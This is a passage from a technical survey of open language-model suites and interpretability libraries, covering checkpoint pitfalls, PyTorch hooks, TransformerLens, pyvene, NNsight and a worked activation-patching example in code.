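Pythia is poorly suited to studying how a model learns to solve harder problems. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU and has a context window of only 2,048 tokens, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Liu and colleagues excluded the Pythia models below 410M because they performed too poorly on the study's tasks.

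In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) used a model's activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. As training went on, the predictions became better for the left half of the brain than for the right. To find out which of the model's abilities developed at the same time, they tested grammar, arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning at ten checkpoints. They chose OLMo 2 7B because, as far as they knew, it was the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints for this. The difference between the two halves of the brain appeared together with grammatical ability and did not track the other skills. They found the same pattern in Pythia's 2.8B and 6.9B models, so the result does not depend on one training recipe.

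OLMo 2 is useful as a second case in this way, but He and colleagues point out that its architecture, tokenizer, data, optimiser and schedule all differ from Pythia's. Comparisons also depend on whether progress is measured as a percentage of training or in tokens. Pythia's unembedding matrix reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and OLMo 2's between 1% and 3% of the way through its main training stage. These percentages look similar, but they correspond to about 1 to 3 billion tokens for Pythia and about 40 to 120 billion for OLMo 2. The OLMo 2 window is also less certain, because its peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

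OLMo 3 has the most complete public record. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs for every model. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how complete that record is by retraining the 7B model from scratch with different software and on Google's TPUs. Their model matched the original on training loss and held-out tests. The two models may still have different attention heads, or the same heads in different places, because these vary between runs of the same recipe.

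Olmicro is Ai2's attempt to update Pythia. Its 2.7B model averages 56.5 on Ai2's set of benchmarks, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Pythia uses the same text for every model size, so its small models train on far more tokens per parameter than its large ones. Olmicro's main training stage uses 423 billion tokens for the smallest model (about 1,500 per parameter) and 5.07 trillion for the largest (about 1,900 per parameter). Its models should therefore be at more similar points in their training, but a difference between them could come from the amount of text as well as from size.

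The architecture is a bigger obstacle for interpretability. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, carrying a running summary from one token to the next, and only one fifth use ordinary attention. Methods that search for induction heads or patch individual heads can cover only that fifth. The models also have no position encodings, so findings about heads in Pythia or GPT-J may not carry over to Olmicro. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they can't show what happens within the first 1,000 steps.

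### Fine-tuning, one stage at a time

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, one marked as better. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a program verifies as correct. If a developer releases only the base model and the finished assistant, a researcher cannot tell which stage caused a difference between them.

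In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ten series of models whose fine-tuning stages are all public. Five come from OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, or six counting the updated OLMo 3.1, and the rest from Zephyr and Ai2's Tülu models.

One study measured how far each model's replies adopted the user's writing style, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown the fall, but not that SFT and DPO each caused about half of it.

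Researchers can also use the released stages for experiments. Kou and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and reran DPO with Ai2's recipe on part of the original data, adding pairs that favoured replies in the user's dialect. Adding up to 20,000 pairs (14% of the total) made no difference on dialect features that the added pairs did not cover. Adding 60,000 pairs (33%) raised the score on those features in all four runs, by 0.043 on average.

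OLMo 3 7B lets researchers compare three ways of fine-tuning the same base model. Ai2 trained *Think* for explicit reasoning and *Instruct* for conversation, while *RL-Zero* skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses all three, together with the stages of OLMo 2 7B and of Apertus 1.5 8B, another model with public training data. Apertus had reinforcement learning before DPO and OLMo 2 had it after, so a change that follows DPO in both models is less likely to depend on the order of the stages.

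Tülu 3 8B provides some of this history for a Llama model. Ai2 built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and released the SFT, DPO and final versions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with the user, includes these versions and Meta's Instruct model. Tülu 3 and Meta's Instruct model start from the same weights, so differences between them must come from fine-tuning.

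### The effects of training text

Liu and colleagues included LLM360's two 7B models because they come from one project but were trained on very different data, mainly natural language for Amber and more code for Crystal. The pair is useful for checking whether a finding holds when the training data changes, but it is weaker evidence that data caused a difference, because the two training runs also differed in other ways. Isolating the effect of data requires two runs of the same recipe on different data, as with Pythia's standard and deduplicated sets, or retraining from a checkpoint on altered text.

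BLOOM is still useful for questions about how models handle different languages. Its training text covers 46 languages, and about 70% of it is not in English. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured how much 21 models share representations across languages. Of the five model families they used, only BLOOM had public figures for the proportion of each language in its training data, so they could not directly test how the mix of languages affects this sharing.

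OLMo 3 is the clearest choice for questions about fine-tuning data, because Ai2 publishes the preferred and rejected reply in each preference-training pair. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, used OLMo 3 to investigate why preference training had improved the model overall but made it more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred reply went along with a harmful request, then tested changes to the data. It also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change researchers would be unlikely to test for. Researchers could detect a greater willingness to answer harmful requests in any model by comparing versions from before and after training, but they need the training data to find the examples responsible.

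### Why many studies still use Llama, Gemma or Qwen

Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen have open weights, but their developers have not released the full training data or a series of checkpoints from pretraining. Researchers study these models partly because they are capable and widely deployed, so the findings are about systems that people use. Holmström and colleagues included Qwen3 as an example of a modern model trained at large scale. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia.

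Open-weight models can be only slightly more capable than the best fully open ones. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in other languages. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.67, SmolLM3 averaged 0.65 with fewer than half the parameters, and BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.60.

A researcher who chooses Qwen cannot study questions that need checkpoints or training data, and can see only the combined effect of fine-tuning. One way round this is to look for a cause in an open series and then check whether popular models show the same overall effect, as Kou and colleagues did. In all ten of their open series, DPO favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, after they adjusted for how likely each reply already was. Of 14 further comparisons, nearly all between the base and final versions of popular models, twelve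 showed the same preference and two were inconclusive. This makes the result more likely to be general, although in the popular models the preference could have come from any stage of fine-tuning.

### Ready-made tools favour certain models

Released interpretability tools also affect which model researchers choose. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature represents something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. A transcoder is a related network that takes the same input as an MLP block and uses a few active features to reproduce the block's output.

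Training these networks takes a lot of data. He et al. cite two projects that trained similar networks on activations from 400 million and 800 million tokens. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, saving the activations of 400 million tokens at a single layer would take about 3.3 TB at two bytes per number. Researchers can avoid that work by downloading finished networks, which Google DeepMind provides for Gemma 2 in Gemma Scope and for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters in Gemma Scope 2. Being able to compare features across model sizes without training their own networks is a strong reason to choose Gemma.

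Anthropic's circuit-tracing library, released in May 2025, adds to this advantage. It produces an attribution graph, a partial map of the features that led a model to a particular output and how they influenced one another. Users can change a feature's value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* gives examples for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and the Gemma graphs use transcoders from Gemma Scope. The Neuronpedia website lets people create and explore graphs without installing the library. But a graph for Gemma-2-2b describes only the finished model, and nobody can trace its features back through training.

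Some tools now exist for models with saved training checkpoints. He et al. released sparse dictionaries, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, for Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and for OLMo 2 7B. Each covers 32 checkpoints, so researchers can follow a feature as it grows or fades during training. The dictionaries describe the unembedding matrix, not the activations inside the model, so training them took little compute. The one for the 6.9B model took four to eight hours on four GPUs.

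Shared dictionaries make studies easier to compare, but a dictionary is only one of many possible descriptions of a model. He et al. note that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. So if two studies find the same feature using the same Gemma Scope file, the second does not add independent evidence that the feature is a natural unit of the model.

### Faults in released checkpoints

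Checkpoints are large files that few people load in full, so mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they examined were byte-identical copies, in five pairs with different step labels:

| Model | Steps with identical files |
|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 10,000 and 500,000 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1,000 and 10,000 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 250,000 and 300,000 |
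| BLOOM-3B | 200,000 and 250,000 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 100,000 and 200,000 |

Holmström and colleagues could not tell which label in each pair of identical checkpoints was correct, so they dropped both. If they had kept the copies, the 1.7B model would have seemed to learn nothing between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The 560M model would have seemed either to have finished learning by step 10,000 or to have forgotten nearly everything by step 500,000, depending on which label was wrong. Such errors are especially misleading when researchers are looking for sudden changes, as they were.

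File hashes can catch this kind of fault. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. Hugging Face displays the hashes of large files, so a researcher can check a whole suite for copies before downloading it. But changing a single number in a file changes its hash, so this check misses near copies like those among the Pythia 2.8B files.

Measuring the loss at each step catches more. The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same text of $N$ tokens and computes the average:

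$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, as in Pythia-160M, has a loss of $\ln 50{,}304 \approx 10.8$. The loss should fall steeply from there and then level off. A checkpoint far off the curve probably has the wrong label or did not load correctly. For the BLOOM-560M pair, this check would probably show which label was wrong, because the loss at step 10,000 should be much higher than at step 500,000. It would help less with steps 250,000 and 300,000 of the 1.7B model, whose true losses are probably very close. For OLMo 3, researchers can also compare their results with the published training logs.

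The loss check can also reveal a mismatched tokenizer, which gives the model the wrong token IDs and may not cause an error. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a vocabulary mismatch in later checkpoints of OLMoE, an Ai2 model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Loading the published base model's tokenizer fixed the problem.

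Step labels need checking even when the weights are right. OLMoE's step count restarts in a later training stage, so both the original series and that stage have a "step 5000". SmolLM3's count continues through all its stages, but its developers changed the training at about 3.46 million and 4.22 million steps, so a jump in results at either point may come from the new stage rather than from gradual learning. A study of OLMo 2 by He and colleagues avoided this problem by using only checkpoints from the main stage, whose names give the stage, step and token count.

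Finally, the files behind a model's name can change, as they did when EleutherAI replaced the first Pythia models in 2023. Hugging Face keeps each model's file history and gives every version a unique identifier. Researchers can pin a version by putting its identifier in their code, as Kou and colleagues did for each checkpoint, so that anyone who repeats the work loads the same files. Pinned files can still contain faults, but if someone finds one later, readers can work out which published results used the faulty version.

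## How does a library read and change a model's activations?

Open models usually run in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks that has built-in hooks. Most existing interpretability libraries use these hooks, according to *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), a paper on a newer library. The libraries differ mainly in how much of the bookkeeping they handle.

### A hook in plain PyTorch

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. A module holds some of the weights and has a method called `forward`, which computes an output from an input. Pythia is one module that contains a module for each layer, and each layer contains modules for attention, the MLP and normalisation. The code below loads Pythia-160M and saves the residual stream after layer 4. PyTorch counts from zero, so this is the fifth of the model's 12 layers.

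```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "EleutherAI/pythia-160m"
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
prompt = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
saved = {}

def record(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["layer 4"] = h.detach().clone()

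handle = model.gpt_neox.layers[4].register_forward_hook(record)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt"))
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

`register_forward_hook` attaches the function and returns a handle. The program then runs the model once, and the last line uses the handle to detach the function. According to PyTorch's developer forum, when a program calls a module, PyTorch runs any hooks that may change the input, then the module's own `forward`, then the forward hooks with the output. If a forward hook returns a value, that value replaces the output; otherwise, the output goes to the next module unchanged. All of this happens in a wrapper around `forward`, so calling a layer's `forward` directly skips that layer's hooks.

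After the run, `saved["layer 4"]` holds a tensor, which is a block of numbers with one or more dimensions. This one measures 1 × 14 × 768, for one prompt, 14 tokens and 768 numbers per token. Changing the activation takes a hook that returns something:

```python
def silence(module, args, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    h = h.clone()
    h[:, 9, :] = 0
    return (h,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else h
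```

This sets the vector at position 9, the second "John", to zeros. Every later layer then uses the altered stream, and the change in the final logits shows how much the answer depended on that vector.

### Where plain hooks go wrong

A hook stays on the model until someone removes it. Suppose a notebook cell registers a hook that adds a vector to the stream. If a researcher runs the cell three times without removing the hook, the model adds the vector three times on every later run, with no error message. Similarly, if a researcher registers a corrected version of a faulty hook without removing the original, both run. The `finally` line in the first example removes the hook even if the run crashes.

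Another common mistake is to confuse a tuple with a tensor. Hugging Face layers return either the stream itself or a tuple with the stream as its first entry, depending on the model and the software version. Code written for a tuple takes `output[0]` to get the stream. If the output is already a tensor, `output[0]` is the first prompt in the batch, and `output[0][:, 9] = 0` sets the tenth number of every token's vector in that prompt to zero instead of the whole vector at position 9. The program runs without an error, but the result is meaningless. Printing the tensor's shape before editing it catches this.

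Code can also select the right tensor but the wrong token position. Some software adds a marker token at the start of each prompt, which moves the second "John" from position 9 to position 10. When prompts of different lengths run together, the software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the padding comes at the end, the last position of a short prompt is padding, and the logits there are not the model's prediction of the answer. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that carries out circuit analyses and gave it a separate tool that lists each prompt's tokens with their positions, so that it could find the right position before patching.

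When a model generates text, the hook runs again for each new token. Most programs keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, so every run after the first handles only the newest token. A hook that edits position 9 fails on the second run because that position does not exist there. A hook that edits the last position will change every token the model writes.

A hook that saves the output without copying it keeps a reference to numbers that later code may overwrite, which is why the first example calls `clone`. By default, a forward hook also receives only the inputs that the model passes by position, so if the model passes the stream to its attention module by name, the hook gets an empty tuple. Setting the `with_kwargs` option gives the hook the named inputs too. PyTorch can also attach one function to every module at once, but *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*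 recommends this only for debugging and measuring performance.

### Garçon

Hooks in a notebook work well for a model on one GPU. By 2021, Anthropic was training models too large for a single computer, and its interpretability researchers still wanted to examine and edit them freely. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool they built for this, which Anthropic presented on 22 December 2021.

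A researcher starts a Garçon server by giving it a name and the location of a model's weights. The server works out how many GPUs the model needs, loads the model and lists its probe points. These are named places inside the model, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` for the neurons of one MLP. The researcher writes a probe function in a notebook, attaches it to a probe point and requests a run. Garçon sends the function to the server, which runs one process per GPU and collects results from whichever machine holds them.

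A probe function receives the tensor at its probe point and a save context, an object that stays on the server between runs. The function can store results in the save context and, like a PyTorch hook, can return a changed tensor to replace the original. The researcher fetches the stored results afterwards with a separate command.

Elhage and colleagues use probes that save only the activations a researcher asks for. Saving every activation on every run would be simpler and would let researchers look up whatever they wanted later, but Elhage and colleagues decided against it because of the amount of data in a large model. The probes can also reduce the data before saving it. If an experiment needs only the length of each vector, or the vector at one token, the server computes that and sends back a small result.

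The saving is largest when a calculation runs over a lot of text. Anthropic's researchers often wanted to find the tokens that activate each neuron most strongly. A model with the dimensions of Pythia-12B has 36 × 20,480 = 737,280 neurons, so their activations on a million tokens take up about 1.5 TB at two bytes each. A probe that keeps a running top ten for each neuron stores only about 7.4 million activations and their tokens, which take up less than 0.1 GB. Elhage and colleagues say that sending back the full activations would make such a calculation orders of magnitude slower.

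With this design, even a simple reading takes several steps, so the team also wrote a simpler wrapper, `easy_garcon`, for looking at one text at a time. They came to use Garçon for essentially all their interpretability work, even on models small enough for a notebook, because the server already holds the model and they don't have to wait for it to load. Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's own systems, so other laboratories could copy the idea from the description but could not run the tool.

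### From EasyTransformer to TransformerLens

Neel Nanda, one of Garçon's designers, left Anthropic and began independent research. In the TransformerLens README, he writes that he was extremely frustrated with the state of open-source tooling, because there was good software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He wrote a library called EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, and credits Garçon as the main inspiration for its interface. The project is dated 2022 and lists Joseph Bloom as co-author. When Nanda appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was about to join DeepMind.

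The two tools served different users. Garçon was built to access models spread over many machines. Nanda argued that researchers could solve many important problems with a small model in a notebook. For a time, his library could not split a model across GPUs, so it could not handle models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

TransformerLens gives researchers access to quantities that exist only partway through a module's calculation, which they often want but can't reach with plain PyTorch hooks because those attach only to modules. Hugging Face's attention module for Pythia, for example, multiplies the stream by one large matrix to get a single tensor containing the queries, keys and values of all the heads. It then splits the tensor, applies the rotary rotation and computes the attention weights, all inside one `forward`. A hook on the large matrix records queries and keys before the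 rotation, and the researcher has to write code to separate the heads. To change an attention weight before the head uses it, the researcher would have to rewrite the module.

Nanda solved this by writing his own version of the transformer with extra modules called hook points. Each hook point returns its input unchanged, as TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains. TransformerLens places a named hook point at each quantity of interest. The table shows some of these hook points in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, with the shapes of their activations for the 14-token prompt above plus a start marker.

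| Hook point | What passes through it | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.4.hook_resid_pre` | Residual stream before the layer | 1 × 15 × 768 |
| `blocks.4.attn.hook_q` | Each head's queries | 1 × 15 × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.4.attn.hook_pattern` | Each head's attention weights | 1 × 12 × 15 × 15 |
| `blocks.4.attn.hook_z` | What each head has gathered, before it writes to the stream | 1 × 15 × 12 × 64 |
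| `blocks.4.mlp.hook_post` | Neurons after the nonlinear function | 1 × 15 × 3,072 |
| `blocks.4.hook_resid_post` | Residual stream after the layer | 1 × 15 × 768 |

The second dimension of the attention weights indexes heads, whereas in every other tensor it indexes token positions, so an edit meant for position 9 would change head 9 instead.

These names are the same for GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, except that the parallel models have no `hook_resid_mid`, the residual stream between attention and the MLP. TransformerLens 3.0 changed the default names (`hook_resid_post` became `hook_out`), but *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the old ones as aliases.

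The uniform names came from using one transformer implementation for many model families. According to the library's page on the Python Package Index, this lets users run the same interpretability code on another model by changing the model's name. But the shared implementation contained many switches to handle the differences between families, which made the code hard to read. Converting a model to the common format also takes extra memory and scales poorly to large models, according to Poupart's benchmark.

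Researchers mostly use two functions. `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations keyed by hook point name. `run_with_hooks` takes a list of pairs, each a hook point name and a function. It attaches the functions, runs the model once and removes them. This helps prevent leftover hooks, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* calls the "main footgun" of hooking in PyTorch. If a hook crashes partway through a run, it can still stay attached, and calling `reset_hooks` removes it.

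A hook can also compute a result and save only the result, as in Garçon. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses this to find induction heads in GPT-2 Small. It feeds the model ten sequences, each made of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. In the second half, an induction head should attend 49 tokens back, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. The hook averages each head's attention to that position, which reduces 14.4 million attention weights to 144 scores, one per head. Head 5 of layer 5 scores extremely high. The notebook then loads DistilGPT-2 and runs the same code on it.

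### pyvene and baukit

In Garçon and TransformerLens, the researcher writes an intervention as a function. In *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the researcher instead fills in a configuration that gives the layer, the component and the type of intervention, such as replacing an activation, adding to it or collecting it. The library turns this into one set of hooks that save activations and another that set them. Because a configuration is data, the researcher can save it to a file with the model and share both on Hugging Face, and someone else can repeat the intervention without reading the code behind it.

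This suits interventions that draw on several prompts. In one example, Wu and colleagues run GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is". They replace the layer-3 vector for "capital" with the one for "language" from a second prompt, and the vector for "Spain" with the one for "Italy" from a third. "Italian" then appears among the model's five most likely next words. They also reproduced Meng and colleagues' main causal-tracing result in about 20 lines. They acknowledge that supporting such complex interventions makes pyvene less efficient. Token positions are also easy to get wrong. Counting from zero, position 3 of "The capital of Spain is" is "Spain", the fourth token, but Wu and colleagues call it the third token in one place and the fourth in another.

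pyvene's interventions can also contain weights that the researcher trains. Wu and colleagues used this on Pythia-6.9B with prompts such as "Sarah walked because", which the model should continue with "she". They trained an intervention to find the one direction in the activations whose value, when copied from a prompt with a male name, would make the model write "he". They did this for every layer and token, and trained an ordinary probe at each place for comparison. The probe predicted the pronoun with 100% accuracy almost everywhere, while the intervention worked in far fewer places. Most of the places where a probe could read the gender therefore had little effect on the model's choice of pronoun.

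David Bau, who co-wrote ROME, took a more minimal approach in a set of tools now packaged as baukit (README on Ecosyste.ms). The central tool, `Trace`, which Bau published in *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model*, attaches a hook to one named module for the length of an indented block of code and removes it when the block ends, even after an error. It can copy the module's output, edit it, or stop the run once the module has finished, so reading layer 5 of a 36-layer model takes about a sixth of the computation of a full run. `Trace` works on any PyTorch model without changes to the model's code, but the researcher has to use each model's own module names and can't access quantities inside a module.

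### A patching experiment from start to finish

The example below tests where Pythia-160M keeps the information it uses to choose between "Mary" and "John" in the indirect-object task, which Tigges and colleagues studied in the same model. In the clean prompt John gives the drink, so "Mary" is right. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives it, so "John" is right. The experiment runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces one activation vector with the corresponding vector from the clean run.

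```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("pythia-160m")
clean = model.to_tokens("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to")
corrupted = model.to_tokens("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to")
mary, john = model.to_single_token(" Mary"), model.to_single_token(" John")

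def score(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted)
pos = (clean != corrupted)[0].nonzero().item()

def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, pos, :] = cache[hook.name][:, pos, :]
    return resid

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.4.hook_resid_pre", patch)])
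```

The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" at the last token. The line that sets `pos` finds the one token that differs between the prompts, so the code works whether or not the library adds a start marker. The patch then replaces the vector entering layer 4 at that token with its value from the clean run.

Suppose the clean run scores 3.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 2.0. These are made-up numbers, chosen to be easy to follow. The usual summary is the share of the gap that the patch recovers:

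$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the corrupted score, and 1 means that it restored the clean score. A negative value means that the patch pushed the answer further towards "John". In this example, the vector at the second name carries enough information as it enters layer 4 to restore three quarters of the difference. In the TransformerLens notebook, GPT-2 Small scores 4.276 on a similar clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so a recovery of 0.75 would need a patched score of about 2.5.

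To map the whole model, the researcher repeats the patch at every layer and token. Some results are known in advance, so they can be used to check the code. Patching the differing token at layer 0 turns the corrupted input into the clean one, so the recovery there must be 1. Tokens before it have identical activations in both runs, because attention only uses the current and earlier tokens, so their recovery must be 0 at every layer. A map that fails either test probably has a wrong position or a leftover hook. Replacing the stream at every token at once also gives 1 at any layer, because the later layers have no other input. TransformerLens' guide to hooks uses this patch to show the syntax, but it would be uninformative as an experiment.

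On GPT-2 Small, the notebook's map shows the information staying at the second name through the early layers and then moving to the last token. This move appears in the rows for layers 8 and 9, but the responsible heads are in layers 7 and 8, because the patch acts on the residual stream at the start of each layer.

The choice of score affects the result. With the numbers above, and counting only the two names, the probability of "Mary" is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.88 in the patched run, so the same patch recovers about 0.90 instead of 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that components mostly add to the logits, and that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and flattens them elsewhere. If two heads each add 2.0 to the logit difference, taking it from −1.0 to 1.0 and then to 3.0, the first raises the probability by 0.46 and the second by only 0.22,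 so the first head would seem to matter about twice as much.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it reveals components that work against the right answer. When the corrupted run already gives "Mary" a probability near zero, a patch that works against "Mary" can barely lower that probability further, but it still changes the logit difference.

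Recovery is divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so it becomes unreliable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the clean score is 0.3 and the corrupted score is 0.1, a meaningless shift of 0.1 counts as a recovery of 0.5. This matters for early checkpoints and the smallest Pythia models, so studies that track recovery during training should also report the gap.

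Haklay and colleagues copy activations in the other direction, from the altered prompt into the clean run. If the same formula gives 0.75 there, the patch has removed a quarter of the difference.

### What caching costs

By default, `run_with_cache` saves every activation that has a hook point. That costs little for a 15-token prompt on Pythia-160M, but it grows quickly with the size of the model and the length of the text. On Pythia-12B, with its 36 layers, 40 heads per layer and vectors of 5,120 numbers, one prompt of 1,024 tokens needs the following at two bytes per number:

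| What to save | Calculation in bytes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer, last token only | 36 × 5,120 × 2 | 0.4 MB |
| Residual stream after each layer, all tokens | 36 × 1,024 × 5,120 × 2 | 0.4 GB |
| All attention patterns | 36 × 40 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 2 | 3.0 GB |

Attention patterns take the most space because each head has a weight for every pair of tokens. Doubling the prompt to Pythia's limit of 2,048 tokens doubles the residual stream to about 0.8 GB but quadruples the patterns to about 12 GB. The two are the same size when the number of tokens equals the width of a head, which is 128 in this model.

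A full cache holds much more. For each layer, the older version of TransformerLens saves the attention scores, which are as large as the patterns it computes from them. It also saves the neurons before and after their nonlinear function, the queries, keys and values, and several vectors as wide as the stream. With Pythia-12B's dimensions, the cache takes about 13 GB for one 1,024-token prompt, more than half the 24 GB that the weights occupy. A batch of eight such prompts would need over 100 GB, which would not fit on an 80 GB GPU even without the model.

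In TransformerLens, `names_filter` restricts the cache to chosen hook points, and `pos_slice` restricts it to chosen tokens. For 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens, saving the residual stream at the last token takes about 0.4 GB, and saving it at every token takes about 380 GB. The `device` option moves the saved activations to another processor's memory, but according to the documentation, this slows the run considerably.

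## Does the library compute the same thing as the original model?

A hook records what the running code computes, and an interpretability library may not run the model developer's own code. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens copied a model's published weights into Nanda's rewritten transformer. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code and attaches hooks to it. Either design can give numbers that differ from what a researcher expects.

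### Rewriting the model

Rewriting gives every model family the same hook points, but someone has to translate each new architecture by hand. Larson (2026), the main maintainer of TransformerLens since February 2026, describes this in *TransformerLens 3.0* as the worst problem with the first two versions. Larson writes that support for new models lagged behind the field and that any departure from the Hugging Face code could hide a bug.

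TransformerLens' *Releases* lists fixes for some of these bugs. Version 2.9.0 made several models behave more like their Hugging Face versions and fixed a bug that made BLOOM models produce strange output when they reused stored keys and values. Version 2.15.1 corrected the rotary embeddings of Llama models.

Mistakes in rotary embeddings are easy to miss. How fast each pair of dimensions rotates depends on a constant called the base, which is 10,000 in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Suppose a model was trained with a base of 500,000 but the rewritten version uses 10,000. The middle pair should turn by 0.0014 radians per token but turns by 0.01, about seven times too fast. The error is less than a hundredth of a radian between neighbouring tokens, but between tokens 200 positions apart, the angle is 2.0 radians instead of 0.28. A short test prompt might not reveal the mistake, even though heads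 that attend to distant tokens would behave wrongly.

Some mismatches affect only unusual models. Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, and a tiny constant called epsilon prevents division by zero. A comment on the LessWrong post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives code for loading a version of GPT-2 that works without normalisation. The code has to set epsilon again in each layer because TransformerLens overwrites the model's own value. Overwriting it would hardly matter on an ordinary model, but on this one it would switch normalisation back on.

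### Wrapping the original code

A wrapper avoids these faults because it runs the model's own code. NNsight works with any PyTorch model, so researchers don't have to wait for someone to reimplement a model. But they have to use each model's own names for its parts. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, as Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp*. A wrapper also depends on code that Hugging Face can change at any time.

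In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers began returning the residual stream itself instead of a tuple with the stream as its first entry. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts in a batch and adds a vector to `output[0]` to push the model towards some behaviour. The edit reaches all eight prompts in the old version but only the first in the new one, so the average effect is an eighth of its true size. The code still works on a single prompt, so a quick test would not expose the fault.

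Researchers still have to check whether a module's output is a tensor or a tuple. In the version of NNsight released in November 2026, a GPT-2 layer returns a tensor, while its attention module returns a tuple.

### nnterp's automatic checks

nnterp, a small library Dumas wrote on top of NNsight, gives wrapped models a common set of names but still runs Hugging Face's code for the model. For example, `model.layers_output[5]` gets or sets the residual stream after the sixth layer in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, whether the layer returns a tuple or a tensor.

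Each time a researcher loads a model, nnterp checks that the modules' outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. These tests caught the 4.54 change on the first day. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, the attention check also requires that changing the attention weights changes the model's output. This would catch a hook on a copy of the weights that the model never uses, which the shape test would miss.

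Dumas describes the checks as sanity tests, which can miss subtle bugs. For example, if a hook returned the stream from before a layer instead of after it, the tensor would still have the right shape, and editing it would still change the output. Access to attention weights is especially fragile because nnterp finds them through the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code, which a new release can change. Accessing the weights also requires the slower "eager" version of attention, which computes them explicitly.

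Dumas's list of tested model classes includes those of GPT-J, BLOOM and SmolLM3, but not Pythia's. nnterp's documentation suggests that an untested model probably works if it loads. For a Pythia study, it would be safer to also compare a few activations with those from plain PyTorch hooks.

### Folding the normalisation weights

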